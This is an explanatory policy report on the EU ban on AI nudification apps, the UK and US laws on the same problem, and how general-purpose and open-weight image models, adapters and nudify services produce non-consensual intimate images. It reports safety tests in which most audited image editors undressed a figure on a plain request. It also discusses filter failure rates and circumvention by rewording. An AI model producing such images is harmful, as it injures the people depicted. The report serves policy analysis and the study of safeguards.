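# Banning an AI application when general-purpose models can do the same thing on request

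## What is being banned, and what can general-purpose models do instead?

A nudify service is a website, app or chat bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a sexual image of that person. A European Union ban on these services took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026), nobody may now market, deploy or use in the EU an AI system that generates intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act of 2024.

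General-purpose image editors can also undress people in pictures, even though nobody sells them for that purpose. In the summer of 2026, the technology watchdog AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing tools on a large public platform for sharing AI models (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). To avoid harming a real person, its researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture. They made one plain request to undress the figure, without trying to trick the model. Seven of the nine complied. People also use such editors to change a background or a haircut, and a law against nudify services does not restrict that use.

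### The terms

An application-level ban is a law that forbids making, supplying or using an AI tool for a named purpose but leaves the underlying technology lawful. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks, depending on the user's instructions. This is the ordinary definition, and it is close to the one that *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, an article in Security Management, takes from the International AI Safety Report. The AI Act has its own legal definition.

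A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can filter, log and change what it does. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set by training, also called "weights"), run them and alter them. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to add or remove behaviour. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes the larger model's output without changing the model itself.

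A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing forbidden output, such as filtering the training data or closing a user's account. A refusal occurs when a model or its filters decline a request.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without their consent. The images at issue here are mostly synthetic. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, including synthetic ones where the law covers them. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, explain that campaigners object to the older phrases "deepfake pornography" and "child pornography" because the word "pornography" suggests consent, which the adults did not give and children cannot give.

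### From base model to payment firm

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources and identified 11 kinds of technology behind synthetic NCII. The process starts with a base model, which has learned to make pictures from a very large collection of images. Researchers have found pornography, NCII and known CSAM in several of the best-known public collections, so a base model can gain some ability to produce such material without anyone intending it. An adapter may then add explicit content in general or the likeness of one particular person. Newer editing models often need no adapter for a likeness, because the user supplies a photograph of the person.

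The model then has to run on a computer, which a nudify business can rent. The business usually also relies on outside services to deliver its pages and log its users in. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites, in which 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 let people sign in with a Google account. Some model-sharing platforms also supply the computing. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised this in a July letter to one that stores models and lets visitors run them in a web browser.

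Users of a nudify site or app see a place to upload a photo, a menu and a payment page, but the model behind it is mostly unknown. Ding and colleagues knew of no study that connected nudify apps to particular models, since operators rarely name the one they use. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, have since found that at least two of the sites they examined send photos to a model that the sites label as a well-known open-weight model from a large technology company. Two cases are few, and the labels could be wrong, but the cases show how a general-purpose model can be part of a product that the law bans.

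The tool makers depend on intermediaries, companies that bring them users and money but do not make the tool. App stores list the apps. In early 2026, a watchdog counted 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, as cited by Ding and colleagues. Search engines lead people to the sites, social networks carry the advertisements, and card companies and digital wallets handle the payments. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general in the US wrote to payment firms asking them to stop serving such sellers.

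Payment firms can influence which models a platform hosts, but users can move those models elsewhere. In 2025, a model-sharing platform under pressure from payment firms banned models that recreate the likeness of real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another platform, 404 Media reported that year.

### Three routes to the same image

A nudify service requires the least effort from its user. According to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026), signing up takes only an email address, the first few images are free, and an ordinary portrait is enough. Mantzarlis and Shultz tried ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture. None rejected it on content grounds, eight began the alteration without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Where sites charge, prices start as low as six US cents an image, according to an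 earlier audit cited by Cui, Wu and Zhang in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). As far as Mantzarlis and Shultz could tell, the operator's main concession to the law is to have users tick a box or click past a warning about consent. The operator could stop all this at once but makes its living from it, so stopping it falls to public authorities and the intermediaries.

Using a hosted general-purpose model requires only typing a request, on a free account or a subscription. A single company can screen the instruction, the uploaded photo and the finished picture, keep a record, and close the account. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Getting past a refusal takes time and persistence.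 But a provider has to apply safeguards everywhere people can use its model. When X limited its Grok chatbot's image tool to paying subscribers in January 2026, other people could still reach the same model through Grok's own site and app.

Running an open-weight model at home is the hardest route for the user, and also the hardest for anyone else to block. The model is free, but the user needs a capable computer and enough patience to install and configure the software. Cui and colleagues point out that after release no single body can prevent or even monitor misuse. According to a summary by IISD, a policy institute, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* similarly found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. The remaining controls are the developer's decision about what to release, the platforms' decisions about which adapters to list, and criminal law against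 the person who made the image.

That last barrier seems to be real. For 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected posts from an anonymous image board where people, most of whom cannot make synthetic sexual images themselves, post a photograph and wait for someone who can. They identified 24,105 such images and videos. A small group of makers kept the exchange going, and the most active contributed 780 items. Some requesters may not have wanted to pay a commercial site, so the requests are not a precise measure of how many people lack the skill. Still, their reliance on others is hard to explain if running a model oneself is as easy as some claim.

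In practice the routes overlap. A nudify site built on an open-weight model sells people without technical skill what a skilled home user can do alone. A platform that runs open-weight models in the browser offers the same capability for free, and AI Forensics found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the tools it audited on one such platform. Unlike with home use, though, a company is in a position to intervene. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year, so a capability that hosted providers manage to restrict is likely to appear in downloadable models soon afterwards.

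### How a product became a request

The first tools of this kind swapped faces. In December 2017, Reddit users put the faces of famous women into sexual images with one. Good results took skill and a lot of material. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial service that required 250 photos of the target and two days of processing to make one video.

DeepNude was a single-purpose desktop program that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. It went on sale on 23 June 2019 at $50 a licence. Four days later a journalist wrote a critical article about it, and the rush of visitors knocked the site offline within a day. The makers then withdrew the program. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* quoted their explanation, "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," and noted that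 existing copies would still work. Ajder and colleagues report that strangers repackaged the software and shared it, two new websites offered a supposedly improved version from $1 a photo, and in July the makers sold the original to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

Even DeepNude was built on a general method. Its creator said he had taken a published image-translation algorithm from the University of California, Berkeley, and trained it on more than 10,000 pictures of nude women, according to The Next Web (2019). That training gave the program its single purpose, making fake nudes of women, and meant that it could not do the same with photos of men. Anyone who wanted to ban it could have cited its name, sales page, training set and output as evidence of that purpose.

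Diffusion models, which spread widely from 2022, learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by a written description. They can depict almost anything that their training images covered. They can also redraw only part of an existing photo, a technique known as inpainting. To depict a particular private person, though, users generally had to fine-tune the model first. One photograph is now enough, whereas earlier research that Cui and colleagues cite put the requirement at about 20 clear ones, which made celebrities easier targets.

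In November 2022 another Berkeley group removed most of the remaining work with *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022), a model that takes a photo and a written instruction and returns the edited photo within seconds, with no fine-tuning for each new picture. The group had no large set of real before-and-after examples to train on, so they used a language model to help write instructions and an image model to generate matching pairs of pictures. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) counts more than 450,000 of these pairs. It lists the study as the first to teach a model to edit from human instructions, and gives "Remove the hat" as an example.

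A user can ask a model of this type to remove a shirt just as they can ask it to remove a hat. What the model draws instead depends on its training images and any safeguards. The product's name, advertising and intended purpose need not be sexual. The forbidden act occurs when a user combines a particular photo with a particular instruction without the consent of the person pictured. The EU rule requires that consent to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", which a model cannot determine from a photograph.

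*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested 155 face-swap apps from the Apple and Google stores, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures per app, to see whether they would put a clothed person's face on a nude body. In 70% of the apps, no technical safeguard prevented this. None of the developers described their app as a nudification app, so a rule based only on how developers present their products would have allowed all 155.

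Many nudify sites still advertise exactly what they do and, as Mantzarlis and Shultz describe, let users choose sex acts and poses from a menu. A regulator can recognise these sites without deciding how to treat general-purpose models. It is harder to classify tools that can make the same images but aren't advertised for that purpose.

### What a ban could achieve without removing the capability

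Copies of open-weight models are already on private computers, so no application-level ban will make these images impossible to produce. Some residual capability will remain, meaning what users can still get from a model with a given amount of effort despite its safeguards. A ban could still be worthwhile for several reasons, each of which needs separate evidence.

Banning nudify sites could reduce the number of people who make such images, because someone who would upload a classmate's photo to a free website may never install a model at home. The danger is displacement, in which users of a closed tool find another way to get the same output. A fall in visits to nudify sites would therefore be weak evidence that fewer people were making the images, unless the use of other tools held steady.

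A ban could make the images harder or riskier to get. If users can get a free image by giving an email address, even a modest price, a wait or a risk of being identified is a large change. How much this deters them depends on who they are, since a determined user will put up with much more than a curious one.

A ban could also mean that fewer people come across these tools. In the Commission's view, app stores are often the main way people get to them, and on the day the ban took effect it sent questions about nudify apps to both big app stores, Google Search and Meta. But publicity can draw more people to the tools, as it did for DeepNude, whose busiest day followed an article condemning it.

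Finally, the law could settle who is responsible. Most American legislation in this area targets individuals. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly targeted technology companies. The EU ban lets people complain about a tool's maker or take it to court, and allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A large provider with European customers has much more reason to strengthen its safeguards before anyone sues than an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe.

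## Do the new laws reach general-purpose models?

As written, the EU ban covers many general-purpose systems, including ones that nobody advertises for undressing people. The new British offences cover fewer, because they depend mostly on the purpose for which someone made or supplied a tool. The main US federal law covers publishing the images but does not cover the tools used to make them.

Much of this difference comes from two kinds of legal test. A purpose test depends on what a person made or supplied a tool for. A foreseeable-outcome test depends on whether a system can predictably produce the forbidden output and lacks adequate safeguards, whatever its maker intended. EU law contains both tests, and a company that fails either breaks the ban.

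### What the EU text forbids

The European Union put the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the Act prohibits outright. The new point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Point (bb) concerns CSAM, as a 2011 directive defines it, regardless of consent or whether anyone could identify the child. The ban therefore includes material showing fictional children, as Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish internet-freedom group.

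Both points apply to "providers" and "deployers", two terms from the original AI Act. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, and one company can be both a provider and a deployer.

Article 5(1a) narrows the ban considerably. A provider breaks the ban if generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions, users can get it without "significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or that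 others report.

A company may therefore train a model that can depict a naked body. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, confirms that providers may keep developing the technical ability to generate images. A company breaks the ban only when it supplies a system that predictably produces forbidden pictures and lacks adequate protection against doing so.

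The word "reproducible" presumably excludes accidents, such as one nude in ten million ordinary requests to change a background, but covers a system that produces nudes on most tries when given a plain instruction. An authority would need repeated trials to tell the difference, and the regulation does not specify how many trials to run or what success rate counts as reproducible.

Under Article 5(1b), the ban also excludes edits that neither expose more of a person's intimate parts nor change the sexual activity shown, so someone can brighten or caption an existing nude photo without the software's provider violating point (ba). According to Recital 12, the ban does not affect cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, or nude pictures that depict no identifiable person. Virtual try-on apps and medical simulations stay lawful if they expose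 nothing intimate or have the person's explicit consent. Legislators cite these limits as part of their case that the ban is a proportionate restriction on free expression and business.

### What counts as a safeguard

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could take:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- controls on prompts and outputs, including filters that classify content
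- restrictions on use, and systems that detect abuse
- a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it

None of these is compulsory in itself. Under the recital, preventive measures are adequate if they both match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. A provider that has installed the best known filters would still fall short if they plainly did not work, and one with a low failure rate could fall short if it had skipped a measure that its competitors all use.

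Providers have to plan for users who will try to get around the safeguards. Recital 12 covers foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. Rewording a request is the obvious example. A provider could hardly defend a filter that blocks one word for undressing but misses its synonyms.

The duty continues after launch. When a provider keeps control of a system, for instance by running it through a website, its measures could include monitoring and reporting misuse, within privacy law. If users defeat the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. Under the recital, what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A developer cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded to their own computers, and the law does not appear to require it.

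That allowance covers only correction after release. The duty to build in preventive measures beforehand, such as cleaning the data or training the model to refuse, has no equivalent exception, although those measures too need only be "reasonable for the specific AI system". Developers also cannot rely on the AI Act's general exemption for open-source software, which, as Alexandersson explains, does not apply to prohibited practices.

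### Who breaks the ban by using a system

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to generate the forbidden material, whether that system is a nudify service or a lawful general-purpose model whose safeguards they have circumvented. A deployer who generates a nude image by accident does not break the ban. Neither does an advertising agency that makes product pictures with an unfiltered model, even if the provider should never have released the model in that state.

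It is less clear whether the ban applies to a private person at home. Article 5(1a) prohibits use only by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. The 2026 regulation did not change that definition. The more natural reading is therefore that the ban on use does not cover a teenager who undresses a classmate's photo on a home computer, though it would cover someone who makes such images for paying customers. Alexandersson, however, believes the ban does apply to private people at home.

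Criminal law can fill the gap, but it varies from country to country. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, producing such images and then making them public. The requirement does not cover images that the maker keeps private. Some countries outside the EU already go further. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a comparison for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes South Korea's law as one of the most comprehensive. Creating a sexual deepfake there carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three. In England and Wales, a 2025 Act applies both to people who deliberately make an intimate image of someone else and to people who ask for one. They commit an offence unless the person shown consented or they reasonably believed that the person had.

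### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fine is based on two figures, €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher figure applies to most companies, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, while a small nudify business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. The fine is therefore a much weaker threat to the typical nudify operator than the headline figure suggests, and it would also be difficult to collect.

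The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities enforce the ban. Under rules the European Union adopted in July, the AI Office is solely responsible for systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. It is also solely responsible for systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems.

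The AI Office would usually supervise a big AI company's chatbot that runs on the company's own model. A national authority would supervise a nudify site that runs a model downloaded from another developer, or an independent photo app that rents a big company's model. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that has "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only edits pictures is general-purpose in the ordinary sense, since its users can ask for almost any edit, but it may not meet the legal definition. If it doesn't, a national authority would probably supervise it even if one company had built the whole product.

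This arrangement puts the larger and more complicated companies under the AI Office, which can demand access to a system, order a company to keep its records, inspect offices in the EU, and impose recurring penalties until the company cooperates. The Office can also close a case by making a company's own promises binding, which might suit a provider willing to improve its filters. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time when a tool can produce an image in seconds.

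The ban took effect before official guidance on it was final. On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The draft supplements its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's older prohibitions. Those earlier guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The new draft still matters to companies because it indicates how one of their two enforcers reads the law, though its wording may change after the consultation.

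### The British offences

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a criminal offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A purported intimate image is, roughly, one that looks like a photograph or film of a real adult in an intimate state but is wholly or partly fake. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police non-statutory guidance on the offence.

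The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. Because this test of purpose is objective, a seller whose site offers menus for undressing people cannot escape liability by labelling it "for entertainment only". The use need not be the thing's only or main purpose, so a prosecutor could argue that a company supplied a product with many uses partly for this one.

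Consent matters only as part of a defence. The accused must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the thing to create such images without the consent of the person shown. In effect, a court considers purpose first and then safeguards.

Section 99 covers more kinds of object than the EU ban. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, and it need only facilitate the creation of the images. That wording easily covers a file of model parameters. The section's territorial scope is narrower, however. It covers acts in England and Wales and acts abroad by UK nationals and bodies formed under UK law, while the EU ban applies to companies anywhere if they offer the system in the EU.

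Under section 99, a platform that stores other people's files commits no offence if it did not know that a user's file was or contained a generator, and promptly removed the file or disabled access once it knew. A model-sharing platform with thousands of adapters therefore has no duty under this section to search them, but it cannot ignore a well-founded complaint. Directors and other managers can also be guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

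For sexual images of children, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a stricter offence in England and Wales, and sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The offence covers making or adapting a thing for creating such images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Unlike section 99, it covers mere possession, but a person has a defence if they did not know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it. In late August 2026, the official text marked all three sections as not yet in force.

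Section 72 depends on the words "made or adapted", and it has neither the reasonable-person test nor the defence of having taken all reasonable steps. Someone who fine-tunes a model on abuse images has adapted it, so the offence clearly applies. A company whose general-purpose model can produce such images because it was careless with its training data has probably neither made nor adapted the model for that use. Under EU law the same company could break the ban through that carelessness, because point (bb) also has the foreseeable-outcome test.

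In February 2026 the British government announced that it would also use the bill to bring all AI chatbots, including general-purpose ones, under the illegal-content duties of the Online Safety Act 2023. Those duties concern how a company manages risks across its service, so they suit a chatbot that wasn't designed to make sexual images much better than a purpose test does.

### The American approach

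The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-generated one. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law does not ban the models that make these images, or require them to have licences or safeguards. A person who generates an image and shows it to nobody does not commit the publication offence, and neither does the company that supplied the software.

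A removal duty has an advantage over a ban on tools because it works the same way whether an image came from a nudify site, a chatbot or a home computer. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US and the UK now require removal within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. It also criticises the EU's existing rules for acting only after the harm and for depending on victims to find and report the images. The American removal duty has the same weakness, since a victim cannot request the removal of an image she does not know about.

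American states can go further than the federal law, though few of their laws explicitly target technology companies. Minnesota's bill, as introduced in 2025, would have required those who control nudification sites and software to block the function for people in Minnesota, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Under such a rule, a court looks at what users in the state can do with the product, and the company can be liable even if nobody publishes anything.

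### Five systems under the two tests

The table compares how the laws would most likely apply to five hypothetical systems. Each is available in the EU and in England and can help turn a photo of a real, clothed adult into a realistic nude. The results are interpretations of each law's wording, not court rulings.

| System | EU purpose test | EU foreseeable-outcome test | UK section 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
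| Advertised undressing site | Breach | Breach | Offence |
| Hosted chatbot without filters | No breach | Breach | Doubtful |
| Same chatbot with good filters that rarely fail | No breach | Probably no breach | Probably no offence |
| Open-weight image editor | No breach | Unclear | Probably no offence |
| Adapter made for nudity | Depends on the kind of nudity, and on whether an adapter is an "AI system" | Unclear | Offence if made to undress real people |

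The new laws clearly cover the undressing site. Its operator might point to the consent box that customers tick, but a customer's tick doesn't show that the person depicted consented. Recital 12 of the EU regulation expects a system intended for such images to enable "reliable collection and demonstration" of that person's consent. The British defence requires all reasonable steps, and a box that nobody checks falls well short of that. A site that verified the identity and consent of everyone shown could perhaps operate lawfully in both places.

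The tests give different results for the unfiltered chatbot. Its provider can truthfully show that it sells a general assistant, that most customers use it for homework and office work, and that its advertising never mentions nudity. This is a good defence under a purpose test but irrelevant under the EU's foreseeable-outcome test, where the provider breaks the ban if an ordinary request regularly produces the image and nothing prevents it. The British result would depend on the circumstances that a court took into account. A company that promoted its lack of restrictions, or left the function running after many complaints, would look more like a supplier of a generator than a company that had only been negligent. Negligence alone is hard to describe as supplying something "for use" in this way.

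Good filters make a chatbot more likely to be legal, but whether they "reliably prevent" forbidden output depends on whether the authority counts requests, persistent users or the total number of victims, and the regulation does not specify which. If a filter fails once in a hundred attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. If it fails once in a thousand attempts, that chance falls to about 10%, but ten million attempts across all users would still produce about 10,000 forbidden images.

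Article 5(1a) requires measures that reliably prevent the output, whereas under recital 12 they need only sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers will rely on the recital when victims cite the article against them. The recital's version seems more workable, since no known filter is perfect, and requiring zero failures would in practice ban image generators that can edit photos of people. But it makes the other duties more important. In the example above, a provider that closes an account after five refused attempts removes most of the persistent user's chances of getting the output, even without improving the filter.

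The open-weight editor raises a different problem, because the EU ban applies to an "AI system". Under the original AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Alexandersson therefore thinks the ban can apply to someone who modifies a general model and supplies a finished system for forbidden images, but does not obviously apply to someone who distributes only the weights. A company that offers the same weights through a web page with an upload button is clearly supplying a system, so the law may treat the same model differently depending on whether it is offered as a download or in a browser.

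If a court does treat a release as a system, perhaps because the developer bundled the weights with software to run them, much depends on whether users need a "significant technical modification" to make the editor undress people. If it does so on a plain request, as most of the models in the AI Forensics test did, users need no modification, and the developer must show adequate safeguards. If the developer has removed the ability and users have to train it back in, the developer has a strong argument that the modification is significant.

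The hard case is an adapter that one skilled person may spend weeks making, but that thousands of others can then download and add to the model in minutes. The modification is significant judged by the maker's work, but minor judged by the user's. If a court considered the user's effort, the model's developer would be responsible for a much larger range of misuse, including misuse made possible by strangers. If it looked instead at the technical change to the model, the developer would no longer be responsible once someone else had made the adapter. The regulation's phrase fits either reading, though the word "technical" slightly favours the second.

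Shultz and colleagues wanted the new EU rules to deal explicitly with the misuse of open-weight models and to cover gateway sites, which show a named person's portrait or biography beside a link to an AI tool. They found such sites for 22 members of the European Parliament. The adopted text mentions neither the misuse of open-weight models nor gateway sites. Someone who only links to a tool does not supply an AI system, so the ban probably applies to the linked service but not to the gateway site.

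British law is stronger than EU law against adapters. An adapter made to undress people is information in electronic form that facilitates the creation of fake intimate images, and a reasonable person could usually tell what it is for from its name, description and sample pictures. The adapter's purpose is also clear under EU law, and Alexandersson treats a developer who makes such an add-on for an open-weight model as a provider. But a defendant would argue that the adapter is at most part of a system, because it can do nothing without the larger model.

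An adapter for nudity in general is a harder case still. The EU ban on non-consensual images does not cover sexual images of adults who do not exist, and the adapter's maker can say it is meant for making those. Anyone can foresee that some people will combine it with an image editor and a photograph of a colleague. But the editor's developer would argue that its model had to be modified, the adapter's maker that a file of parameters is not a system, and the user that making a picture at home is a personal activity. If courts accepted all three arguments, nobody would have broken the EU ban, even though it was written to prevent such images. In England the user would still have committed the separate offence of creating the image.

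## Where do people get these images made?

No source fully breaks down how many of these images come from nudify services, hosted general-purpose models and open-weight models run at home. Several studies have each measured part of one route, but they count different things.

Suppose a man goes to a nudify site five times in a month and makes 20 pictures of two women he knows. A traffic analyst would count five visits and one unique visitor, someone measuring output would count 20 images, and the police would count two victims. Nobody can convert one of these figures into another without knowing how a typical user behaves, which is mostly unknown.

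With that caution, nudify services seem to have the largest measured audience. On one well-studied image board, most of the material that researchers have traced came from open-weight models. A hosted chatbot with weak safeguards can also produce an enormous number of images in days. A ban on nudify services alone directly affects only the people who use them.

### The audience for nudify services

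The widest survey is *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group. ISD's analysts searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed the links they found, and added sites linked on social media. They reviewed each site by hand and kept 181 that offered to turn an uploaded picture of a real person into a sexual image or video. For ethical reasons they generated no images, so they judged each site by what its pages offered.

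The 181 sites had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month on average between December 2025 and March 2026. The most popular had more than 9 million. These are modelled estimates from the web analytics firm SimilarWeb, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The total appears to add up each site's visitors, so a person who visited three sites would be counted three times.

A bigger problem is that the list includes some face-swap tools, clothes-changing tools and general picture and video editors. Most of the tools promoted themselves mainly for undressing people, but ISD does not separate their traffic from the rest. The 40 million therefore includes an unknown amount of traffic for ordinary editing. On the other hand, the list leaves out phone apps and chat bots, and ISD found at least 36 bots that produce such images on Telegram alone.

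The ten busiest sites received 161 million visits from December to February, or roughly 54 million a month. Just over half of those visits came directly, without a link from a search engine or another site, which suggests that many people already knew the sites. About 3.1 million visits appeared to come from the UK, though people can disguise their location. ISD could apparently reach 163 of the 181 sites from the UK on 1 April 2026, and only two of them verified that users were adults. Section 99 came into force almost three months later, so these figures predate the British and EU bans on the tools.

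There are fewer businesses than sites. When ISD examined 28 of the busier sites, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator. Some operators use different sites for different kinds of customer, and the spare addresses also protect them if one goes down. Traffic figures for a single address can therefore understate how much a service is used. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) put one frequently reported service at 1.98 million visits in October 2025, counting only its main address.

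### What the services sell

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, carried out the first systematic audit of these services. They chose 20 easily found websites from campaign groups' lists and from articles ranking the "top" apps. In July 2024 they went through each site as a new customer would, recording what it showed, what it offered and how much it charged. They did not upload anyone's picture, so their findings on features are based on what the sites advertised.

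On the sites' cheapest paid plans, an image cost 31 US cents on average, with prices ranging from six cents to a dollar. These figures exclude one service that charged $20 an image and passed the photo to a human "expert" who used AI tools offline. Eight sites offered a free nude image but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark until the customer paid.

Eighteen of the 20 sites advertised automatic undressing, and nine would also place the person in a sexual scene. Nineteen specialised in women.

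Half the sites stated in their terms of service that users needed the consent of the person pictured, and seven of those also stated it where a customer would normally see it. Gibson and colleagues found no site that verified consent. Seven sites required the person pictured to be an adult, but stated this only in their terms of service.

The audit covers a small sample and is more than two years old, so the prices may have changed. ISD's more recent range is similar, at 10 to 50 cents an image for customers who buy credits.

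### What runs behind the upload page

Many nudify services appear to be simple interfaces to general-purpose open-weight image models. The site sends the customer's photo and a ready-made instruction to the model, then returns the result. The operator supplies the web page, the computing power and perhaps an adapter, but someone else made the model.

The evidence that these sites run on general-purpose open models is fairly good but indirect. Many of the sites that Gibson and colleagues audited described themselves as built on other people's open-source models. Nobody checked these claims, but operators have no obvious reason to invent them. ISD also states that such tools typically run on general-purpose open models, but it does not identify the model behind each of its 181 sites. The most specific evidence comes from the two sites where Mantzarlis and Shultz found a label naming a well-known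 open-weight model.

Some sites may not run a model at all. Five of the 20 audited services sold access to their system through an API, a connection that lets other software send in photos and receive the results. A buyer can use it to open what looks like a new nudify service without training or installing anything. Prices for access ranged from $20 to $299, with an average of $92. The most expensive option, billed monthly, included a manager and a marketing plan for customers who wanted to resell the service.

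An operator can also train a program for this one purpose, as DeepNude's did, and some current services may have done so. A specially trained model would be harder for users to replace than a standard one, but fine-tuned models also circulate freely. Cui and colleagues found working links to 4,216 of them in the threads they studied and the guides linked there. The publishers had explicitly labelled 1,451 of these models as sexual. Almost all of the sexual ones were on a single public archive, and the original hosts had deleted 63% of the models shared there at least once.

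When the authorities close a service of this kind, its users lose the upload page, the rented computer and the technical choices that someone made for them. The model remains available to anyone who has a copy or can download one, so skilled users lose little. Users who cannot install the software have to find another site, and API access makes a replacement cheap to open. Closing a supplier that serves several sites would probably achieve more than closing one of those sites, at least until the sites found a new supplier.

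### What people make and request on 4chan

Cui and colleagues collected their 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos from 4chan, an anonymous image board. They copied 3,661 archived threads, dated 27 January to 8 March 2026, from one of its boards. The threads contained 80,366 posts and 49,874 media files, many of them ordinary photographs or jokes.

The researchers first used a classifier to discard images that were not sexual. A commercial detector then identified 13,539 of the rest as wholly AI-generated. Because it tends to miss photographs in which only the clothing has changed, they trained a second detector for those, which found another 2,363. They counted all 8,203 videos after checking a random sample of 200 by hand and finding that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content.

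Celebrities were a minority of the people depicted. An AI classifier labeled 55.8% of the items as non-celebrity, counting online influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities. It was right on 88 of 100 test images, so the true figure could be below half if most of its mistakes were celebrities labeled as non-celebrities. The requests are firmer evidence, since about three-quarters of the 16,876 that the researchers identified were for pictures of non-celebrities. The researchers contrast their result with a figure of 4.7% in earlier work, but some of that work covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, so part of the apparent shift must come from the difference in sites studied.

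These percentages are shares of items, not people. The roughly 10,700 celebrity items showed 2,700 different people, an average of about four items each. The researchers give no such count for everyone else, so the number of private individuals shown on the board is unknown.

The detector also estimated which model had made each item. It attributed 42.4% of the wholly synthetic images to one family of open-weight models and 15.3% to another, and 66.5% of the videos to a single open-weight model. The researchers excluded the 2,363 undressing edits, which most resemble a nudify service's basic product, because the detector performs poorly on them.

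The attribution is also strong evidence of which technology people used, but weaker evidence of where they used it. If a nudify site runs an open-weight model, its images will carry the same traces as images made with that model at home. Home use does seem to be common on 4chan, because users there share guides and models for it.

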